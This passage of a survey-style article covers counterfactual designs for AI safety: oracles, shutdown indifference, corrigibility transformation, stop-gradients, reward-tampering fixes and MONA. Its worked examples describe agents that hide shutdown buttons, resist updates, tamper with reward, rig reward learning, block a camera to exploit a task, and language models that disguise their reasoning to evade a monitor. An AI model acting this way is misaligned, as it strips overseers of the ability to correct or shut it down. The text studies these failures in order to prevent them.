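Better experiments can also narrow the range. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated an addiction programme in which some participants receive counselling. Using ordinary trials and observations, they could only place the average benefit between −1.3 and 1.6 on their scale, which left it unclear whether counselling helped. They then simulated an experiment that records which treatment each participant would normally have received before assigning one at random. The bounds became 5.7 to 11.6 for people who would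 normally have gone without counselling, and −2.5 to −0.1 for those who would normally have received it.

### Replaying the noise

In a simulator, designers can observe both sessions for the same user, which is physically impossible with a real person. They run a simulated user with the article, reset her, and run her again with the video and the same random numbers. The average over many users is the exact score in the simulator.

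Some real systems also allow this, because they are software. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) describes a way to infer the random noise behind a text that a language model has already produced. Running an altered version of the model with the same noise then shows what that version would have written instead.

For human users, the answer depends on how the programmers connected the noise to behaviour. A simulator built on either of the two models above would reproduce every experiment exactly, but one would give the video a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Much of the work on counterfactuals in sequential problems uses a single noise model, Gumbel-max. Lally and colleagues criticise this choice because many other noise models also fit. In their three-state example, Gumbel-max gave 0.35 and 0.65, while their own assumptions gave 0.4 and 0.6.

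### Random draws

The designers can also compute a different quantity by using the baseline opinion of a random user instead of this user's own, as in Taylor and Olah's rule and Farquhar and colleagues' practical baselines. They can then compute the score from experimental data alone.

In the two-model example, the video now scores 0.5 whichever model is true. The article also scores 0.5, although any experiment would show that it earns 1. Random draws break the link between a user's session and her own opinion even for the baseline action, where nothing is in doubt.

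In a more careful version, statisticians keep the user's own value of the witness in one of its two roles and replace it in the other with a "recanting twin", a random draw from people with the same known characteristics. The resulting effect is zero if the path affects nobody, and it has the same sign as the exact effect if the path pushes everybody in the same direction.

When a path helps some people and harms others, the two can disagree. Le and colleagues compared them in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the signs differed in 5% to 43% of cases, and the ranking of paths by size differed in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between a person's two values of the witness, which no experiment reveals. These figures concern the ranking of paths within one effect, so they don't show how often an agent would choose the wrong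 action, but they suggest that it could happen often when users react in opposite ways.

### Splitting the action

Another approach is to find an experiment that physically cuts the chosen paths. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory in which an action has separable parts, each responsible for some of the paths. For example, nicotine-free cigarettes separate nicotine from the rest of smoking. Once researchers can set the parts separately, they can use a randomised trial to answer a question about paths, without nested counterfactuals.

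Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a case where this works although the formula for a single decision fails. An AI system issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises red cars. Colour may also affect speed, because pedestrians and other drivers react to it. The auditors want to know how often a car would get a ticket if it looked red but drove as it does when blue. Unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both the speed and the footage, so even a trial that assigned cars to drivers at random would not answer the question. But the auditors can film blue cars and recolour them red in the footage, so that the system sees a red car moving at the speed of a blue one.

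The recommender's designers could do the same if they found one feature of a post that affects only clicks and another that affects only opinions. Splitting does not solve the problem of a recanting witness, though, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* shows that its theory and nested counterfactuals differ here. Even if engineers could make a user's opinion respond to a false session length, they would have to supply the length her session would have had after the article, which nobody knows. Supplying a random length would give them the random-draw score again.

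### Wrong scores without the incentive

An inaccurate score may still remove the incentive to influence the delicate variable. Suppose the video also earns 0.1 directly, and compare how the agent would choose under each method:

| Method | Article's score | Video's score | Agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, if the first model is true | 1 | 1.1 | Video |
| Exact, if the second model is true | 1 | 0.1 | Article |
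| Assumed independence | 1 | 0.6 | Article |
| Random draws | 0.5 | 0.6 | Video |

All four methods hold the opinion at a value that does not depend on the post under consideration, so the agent has no control incentive on it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that their own estimates will sometimes be inaccurate but always remove the incentive.

Designers can thus check from the graph that the incentive is gone, without knowing which model is true. How well the agent chooses depends on the accuracy of the scores, which experiments can check only in part. Researchers can compare the article's score of 0.5 with the 1 it really earns and see that random draws are misleading here. Le and colleagues offer a similar test for recanting twins. The exact effects of the two paths through the witness can't be identified separately, but their sum can, so researchers can compare it with the sum of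 the two estimates. If the sums differ, at least one estimate is wrong by at least half the difference, but matching sums don't show that the estimates are right, because their errors may cancel out.

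## Using a rare random event as the baseline

If designers can make the baseline happen occasionally, they do not have to model it. They can connect the agent to a random device, such as a quantum measurement, that occasionally cuts the path. If the agent can neither influence nor predict the device, the episodes in which it cuts the path are a fair sample of all episodes. The designers can then observe those episodes and score the agent on them alone.

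### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. That still leaves it a way to manipulate people, because they read the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst: some possible answer would persuade the users to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

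1. Users ask for the value of some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer $o$.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer.
4. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, measures $F$ and scores the answer.

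Let $E$ be the erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is highest when the forecast equals the true expected value. One such rule is the negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. With this rule, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]-o\big)^2\Big).$$

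The oracle cannot change $P(E)$, and it cannot affect the value of $F$ after an erasure because nobody has read $o$. Only the last term depends on the answer, and it vanishes when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, so the oracle reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. The oracle gains nothing by writing an answer that would persuade users to release it, because its reward is 0 whenever they read the answer.

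Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on partly self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a company would earn 6 if the forecast stayed secret. Once investors and customers have read a forecast of $o$, the company earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6o = 4.2 + 0.6o$. An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after publication, has no error if it forecasts 10.5, because the company then earns 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 when that forecast is published. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the earnings of 26 such companies. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because under this formula every company earns 30% more than the published forecast.

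For the design to work, the oracle must not know in advance whether its answer will be erased. If it knew that people would read the answer, every answer would earn 0, and it would have no reason to prefer an honest one. The oracle must also be unable to influence the device. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer earns at most 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so.

### The price of hiding answers

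The oracle learns only from erased answers. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the designers need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers, and the users lose those 1,000 answers. Rarer erasures make the oracle more useful from day to day but slower to train.

The automatic system must also be able to measure the outcome when nobody has acted on the answer. For example, if users ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. If users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again.

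Erasure cuts every path that runs through people reading the answer, which is sometimes too many. Hiding a post from a user keeps it from changing her opinion but also prevents her from clicking on it, so the method provides no score for the two-post recommender. It also cannot predict what will happen once people have read the answer. For an investor who wants to know next year's profit after publication, the correct figure is 7.8, but the oracle's answer is 6.

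For warnings, though, users want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing prevents the infections, so no single published forecast can be right. If policymakers do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would forecast many infections. Policymakers would then introduce distancing, which would prevent the infections and make the forecast wrong.

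The paper's own remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible reaction, for example many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay correct after publication if they affect infections only through the decision on distancing. This condition is hard to meet when people react in many ways that nobody has listed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle. People do read its answers, but it can only choose from a short list of answers thought to be safe. People can ask it about events that happen after they read the answer. However, the oracle can still pick a self-fulfilling answer from the list, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions where reading the answer does not change which answer is best.

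Holtman avoids the loss of data by erasing answers only in the planning world. The oracle computes each answer in a model where nobody reads it, although in reality people read every one. This means the designers must again rely on a model of something they never observe.

### One customer in a hundred

The same method can work for an agent that does more than answer questions. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* gives the example of a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and the robot judges a customer's age correctly two times in three. A human checks the identity card of one customer in a hundred, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by one point. The robot also loses a point whenever it asks for a card itself. At the bar, it gains a point for serving somebody with a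 wristband and loses one for serving somebody without.

The robot earns about 0.5 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to customers who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband and serves drinks to children.

The remedy is to count the bar reward only for customers the human checked. The robot gets plus one for each drink served to an adult in this group and minus one for each drink served to a minor. It can control who wears a wristband, but not who is an adult or whom the human picks. It now gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. This works well only if the human picks customers at random. If the human mostly checked people who looked young, the scored customers would no longer resemble the rest.

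The paper also proves a result about effective disbelief that explains the oracle's behaviour. Let $Z$ be an event whose probability the agent cannot affect, and suppose the agent receives a constant $c$ if $Z$ happens and its usual reward otherwise. Its expected reward is then

$$c\,P(Z) + \big(1-P(Z)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{not } Z].$$

Only the last factor depends on what the agent does, so the agent behaves exactly as if $Z$ were impossible. For the oracle, $Z$ is the event that people read the answer, and $c$ is 0.

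### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Utility indifference applies a related idea to a shutdown button. The designers compensate the agent for being shut down, so that it has nothing to gain from preventing a press or from causing one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse a version with two steps. The agent takes an action $a$, people may press the button, and the agent then acts again. Its normal utility is $U_N$, and $U_S$ is a utility that rewards shutting down. The combined utility is

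$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

with the compensating term

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

The first part of $f$ pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. After a press, its expected utility is therefore

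$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] + f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a],$$

the same as without one. Averaging two equal numbers gives the same number whatever their weights, so the probability of a press drops out of the agent's choice. When somebody does press the button, $f(a)$ is already fixed, and the agent can only increase its utility by shutting down properly.

Suppose an agent can work normally, hide the button, or provoke people into pressing it. Either hiding or provoking leaves it with one fewer paperclip. The last three columns give each action's expected utility when shutdown is worth a fixed 0, when it is worth a fixed 20, and when the compensating term is used.

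| Action | Paperclips without a press | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 50% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Hide the button | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent hides the shutdown button if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes someone into pressing the button if shutdown is worth too much. The compensating term removes both incentives. A well-chosen constant, such as 10, would also work here, but only until the agent's prospects changed. For example, an agent that inherited a fortune would again have a reason to hide the button.

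The effect of the compensation also depends on when the designers calculate it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that receives, on shutdown, whatever it would have expected once it reached the button. This agent may still go around the button if it expects more from another route. The paper suggests giving it what it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

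### No reason to keep the button working

The compensation also covers damage that the agent does to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery. Suppose that writing software that halts the machines on command takes extra work, so the agent makes 9 paperclips instead of 10. A safe shutdown is worth 0, and one that leaves the machines running is worth −1,000. With the safe software, $f$ is 9 − 0 = 9, and the agent gets 0 + 9 = 9 after a press. With the unsafe software, $f$ is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10, so it picks the unsafe software. The agent will not give up even a small fraction of a paperclip to improve the shutdown, however bad it would be, or to repair a broken button.

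Soares and colleagues think this problem is hard to fix, because it follows from the agent behaving exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until somebody presses the button. One alternative is to rank the goals instead of balancing them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has the agent maximise several utilities in strict order, with the ordinary task last. One higher-ranked utility concerns the predicted probability that a shutdown will succeed, which the optimal policy leaves unchanged, so the agent would not give up a working shutdown to do better at its ordinary task. The paper also proves that accepting human intervention and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent could obey every shutdown command and still do harm.

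Researchers also disagree about whether the agent should be indifferent to causing a press. Soares and colleagues want to remove any incentive to cause one, since an agent that wanted to be shut down might do something terrible to make people press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An indifferent agent has no motive to do this. Both concerns seem reasonable, but the first calls for an objective that gives no reward for being shut down, and the second for one that rewards it only when continuing would be disastrous.

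### A random link in the wire

The version that Soares and colleagues analyse compares worlds with and without a press, and these may differ in other ways, which leaves it open to the lottery exploit. The original proposal, by Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, compares worlds that differ only in a random event. Suppose the signal from the button passes through a quantum device that nearly always transmits it ($X = 1$) but very occasionally blocks it ($X = 0$). Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to $X$. Within each group, let $U(E_1)$ be the agent's expected utility if the signal gets through and $U(E_0)$ its expected utility if the device blocks it. In worlds where the signal gets through, the agent's utility $u$ becomes

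$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Before $X$, the agent therefore makes the same decisions whatever the probability of transmission.

Armstrong argues for using a quantum measurement because it is independent of everything that comes before it. Nothing the agent can observe or change at the time of its decision carries any information about $X$, so fixing $X$ at 0 in the calculation conflicts with no other fact. This is not true of a present variable such as a user's opinion, which may share information with other variables that the designers leave unchanged.

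The independence depends on the device. An ordinary computer produces "random" numbers from a starting value that already exists. An agent that learned this value would know $X$ in advance. If it knew that the signal would get through, $U(E_0)$ would be the expected utility of an impossible world, and Armstrong notes that the calculation could then involve dividing zero by zero. Independence also fails if the agent can tamper with the device. A sealed quantum device has no starting value to learn, but only physical security can prevent tampering.

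Even with perfect independence, the agent is indifferent only to whether the signal gets through, not to whether somebody presses the button. It plans as if the device will block the signal, and people who see the button fail may try something else. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an earlier post about the idea, pointed out that such an agent would still avoid alarming its overseer, who might have other ways to shut it down. Armstrong accepted that the explosives in his example might then make little difference, though he thought they might provide some extra time.

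Like Taylor and Olah's agent, this one would take bad bets. To win a single paperclip, it would bet everything it owns that the device will block the signal, because the compensation cancels the loss if the signal gets through.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent an option to refuse updates, meaning a shutdown or a change of goal, without penalty. For each action, the designers estimate how well the agent would do under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent's reward is this estimate, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts updates. It gets the reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and it cares only about this immediate reward.

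In Hudson's grid-world example, an agent heads for a target and crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10, a detour to the button lowers that value by 1, and half of all crossings trigger a request.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
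| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designers only banned refusal, the agent would disable the requests first, because 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts.

Because the agent can refuse a request without penalty, it gains nothing by going out of its way to block one, and the designers do not need to list every way of blocking a request. But the agent would have no reason to avoid an action that blocked requests without leaving it worse off, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that interfering with the update system always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

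The estimates concern a world without updates, which also occurs in practice whenever nobody sends one. Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through the proper channels, without reducing performance before the first request. In grid-world tests, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation prevented this. Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their prompts, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor. This is weaker evidence than the grid-world result because a prompt does not change the goal a model has learned.

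### Blocking the gradient

Forecasters can also lose the incentive to steer events through the way they are trained, without any erased answers. Training usually improves a model in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. Suppose a forecast $p$ of some event changes the event's probability to $f(p)$. The expected score $S(p, f(p))$ then depends on $p$ twice, once through the forecast and once through its effect on the world. A blocked gradient, or stop-gradient, treats $f(p)$ as a constant when it computes the next step. With the squared-error rule, the two gradients are

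$$\text{blocked: } 2\big(f(p)-p\big), \qquad \text{full: } 2\big(f(p)-p\big) + f'(p)(2p-1).$$

The blocked gradient moves the forecast towards the event's current probability and stops when the two are equal. The extra term in the full gradient rewards the forecaster for making the event easier to predict.

Suppose a bank's customers withdraw more money when the published forecast probability of its failure is higher. The bank fails with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$ after a forecast of $p$, and with probability 0.5 if nobody reads a forecast.

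| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Blocked gradient | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 50% | 55% | 0.25 |

The full gradient is always 0.1 here, so it pushes the forecast up to 100%. The forecaster it produces does the most harm to the bank and misstates the danger, but has the lowest error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. By that standard, the full-gradient forecaster is the best of the three.

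Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, one with no ties for the best forecast, the stable points under a blocked gradient are exactly the self-confirming forecasts, those with $f(p) = p$. Taylor and Olah used the same best-reply condition, and it has the same weakness here, since several forecasts may satisfy it. Suppose the bank's customers react all at once, so that the bank fails 10% of the time after a forecast below one half and 95% of the time after any other. Both 10% and 95% are then self-confirming. A forecaster that starts training at 30% ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends up at 95%, and the bank usually fails. The training doesn't push the forecaster towards or away from the worse outcome. A full-gradient forecaster would prefer 95%, because its expected squared error there is 0.0475,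 compared with 0.09 at 10%.

Blocking often happens without anyone planning it. A model that learns from historical data cannot influence those data. Even a model that learns from the outcomes of its own forecasts has a blocked gradient if each step treats the observed outcome as given. But other common methods remove the block. If a model learns which forecasts tend to earn high scores, it also learns which ones make the world predictable. Engineers also favour such forecasts if they train several forecasters and keep those with the best record after deployment, even if each was trained with a blocked gradient.

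Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also exclude this kind of selection in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, updates depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, and the results of deployment do not affect the choice of later predictors. The system also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of specified harms by too much. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with because causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes. In the bank example, a forecast of 95% would be honest, so avoiding it would depend on the check before release.

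Another response is to report more than one number. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) defines an oracle that answers with a set of values. When publication has no effect, the set contains only the usual single forecast. One variant favours no self-fulfilling value over another, so its answer for the bank would have to allow for both 10% and 95%. This would show users that the outcome depends on which forecast they publish.

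## Keeping an agent from steering its own reward

A forecaster that makes events easier to predict raises its score without getting better at forecasting. Agents that act in the world have more direct ways to earn reward without doing their task. They can change the program that computes the reward, or influence the feedback used to train it. They can also take several steps that each look harmless but together set up an exploit.

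*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a certain sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent that receives updates from its manufacturer over a wireless link and writes itself an update that keeps its reward at the maximum.

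### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In their grid-world example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also stand on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to 1 and gathers everything, because at each later step it receives whatever reward the function gives at that time.

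Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary agent that plans at step $k$ adds up $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over all later steps. With current-reward optimisation, the agent instead maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

This removes the arrow from each future reward function to the reward at that step and replaces it with one from today's function. The agent's next action cannot change today's function, so the agent gains nothing directly by standing on the tiles.

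One path remains open, because tomorrow's reward function determines what the agent does tomorrow, which affects the states that today's function scores. An agent that accounts for this has a reason to protect its reward function, so in the grid world it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designers close this path by having the agent plan as if it will always follow today's function. This agent heads for the rocks without avoiding the user. The user corrects its reward function, and it then gathers diamonds. Holtman's paperclip planner treats its input terminal in much the same way.

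For this to work, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world regardless of which function is in force. If other agents could read the function and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked, the agent would again have a reason to change it. The design also has drawbacks. Because the agent doesn't plan for corrections, it may fill the goal area with rocks that it later has to remove, and it doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

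Using today's reward function also doesn't help if the agent feeds it false information about the state of the world. In another version of the grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, and today's reward function would count them as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. The agent's model must predict what the camera will show once the pictures come off, so it has to keep track of the real diamonds. For the remedy to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must contain enough information to show whether it has done the task.

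### Learning a reward function without choosing it

Many reward functions are learned from people while the agent acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

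Suppose the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child cannot change. But if the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, so the child asks the mother.

To define the difference, let $h$ be the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ the environment, which fixes what each parent would answer. A learning process assigns each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$. Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable if there is some rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ for which

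$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

In words, the environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in.

A weaker condition, called unriggability, requires only that the agent's actions do not change the average reward function it expects to learn. This still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if the other side wins. The chance that a white victory will be rewarded is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

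An agent that can rig its learning may even accept a loss under every goal it could learn. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because the child can earn 10 − 1 = 9 points after asking her but only 1 after asking the father.

One uninfluenceable design treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change this fact, but the agent never observes it either, so the designers have to specify how people's feedback depends on what those people want. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or trust feedback that it has corrupted.

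### The reward function that another policy would have produced

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had they never switched the agent on, it can still change the contents, but doing so won't change its goal.

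In general, the designers choose a default policy $\bar\pi$ and set

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\bar\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

This cuts the arrow from the agent's real history to its reward function. The agent instead uses the histories that the default policy would have produced. This is the policy baseline from the recommender example, applied to a reward function instead of a user's opinions.

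Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world based on the child's dilemma. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a probability of one half. Under the default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal.

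| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

Both agents know the parents' answers in the first two rows. In the first row, the ordinary learner still walks to the mother, because banking becomes its goal only if she actually answers. In the second row, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since any answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and earns nothing when the mother would have disagreed. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the right object if it knows what the mother would say, and otherwise asks her.

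Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn to predict what people would have told it under the default policy if the process that produces the reward function is stable and works the same way in the real and counterfactual worlds. They add that the agent may still have a reason to gather information about the counterfactual reward function, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user.

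A counterfactual learner may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. This could happen when correction matters most, because if the agent does something alarming that the default policy would never have done, people's objections are absent from the counterfactual history. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the learning process itself and having the agent plan as though they never will, so that it has no reason to prevent the replacement.

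Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Grading an action that the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a way to stop corrupted feedback from favouring the action that corrupted it, although the feedback can still be corrupted. A person scores how good each action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score at each step.

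An ordinary agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action, so an action that tampers with the scoring inflates its own score. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It takes one, $a$, and asks for feedback on the other, $k$. The action that may corrupt the feedback is therefore independent of the action being scored.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the person's true score for action $k$ in state $s$. Taking action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, which adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever score the agent receives. The agent updates its policy by

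$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The update makes $k$ more likely in proportion to the score. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average contribution of the corruption is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0.$$

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so an update that favours every action equally changes nothing on average.

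For example, suppose the agent can either work, which has a true score of 1, or press a button, which has a true score of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses the button with probability $p$, questions about working return $1+10p$ on average, and questions about pressing return $10p$. Working scores 1 higher for any $p$, so the agent learns to work.

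The independent draw resembles the one in Taylor and Olah's rule, but here it leads to a single solution because the corruption adds the same amount to every score. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the scores for questions about themselves. If the button adds 10 only to questions about pressing, those questions return $10p$ and questions about working return 1. An agent that presses less than 10% of the time will learn to stop, while one that presses more often will learn to press every time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still protects agents that rarely choose such actions, but did not prove it.

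The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent sees ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
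| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval and looking only one step ahead. Without decoupling, such an agent tampered with the blocks only when they lay on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

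The figures average only two training runs for most methods. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested decoupling only with a nearly perfect overseer. Real overseers might find it harder to score actions that the agent never takes, because they would have to imagine their consequences.

### MONA: no credit for later rewards

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prepare an exploit for later. *MONA* develops this idea into a training method for language models and other agents, without decoupling. It trains the action at step $i$ not on the total reward but on

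$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent still acts over many steps, but the training treats each step as an episode of its own. Reward from a later step therefore never makes an earlier action more likely. The method cuts the paths from an action to later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the action, or the paths would reopen.

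In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Suppose it can score once in 5 moves, or block the camera and score twice in 12. The totals are 0.95 and 1.88, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera.

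In the experiment, the overseer judges each move by the reward that a well-behaved policy, which scores only once, would earn afterwards. Suppose a first move towards the hole leaves this policy 4 moves from scoring, and a first move towards the camera leaves it 6. The judgements are then 0.96 and 0.94. After subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the first move, the agent compares 0.95 with 0.93 and heads for the hole.

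*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the data that the MONA researchers released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These results confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original data, not a new training run.

The original researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove an exploit that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

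### Tests with language models

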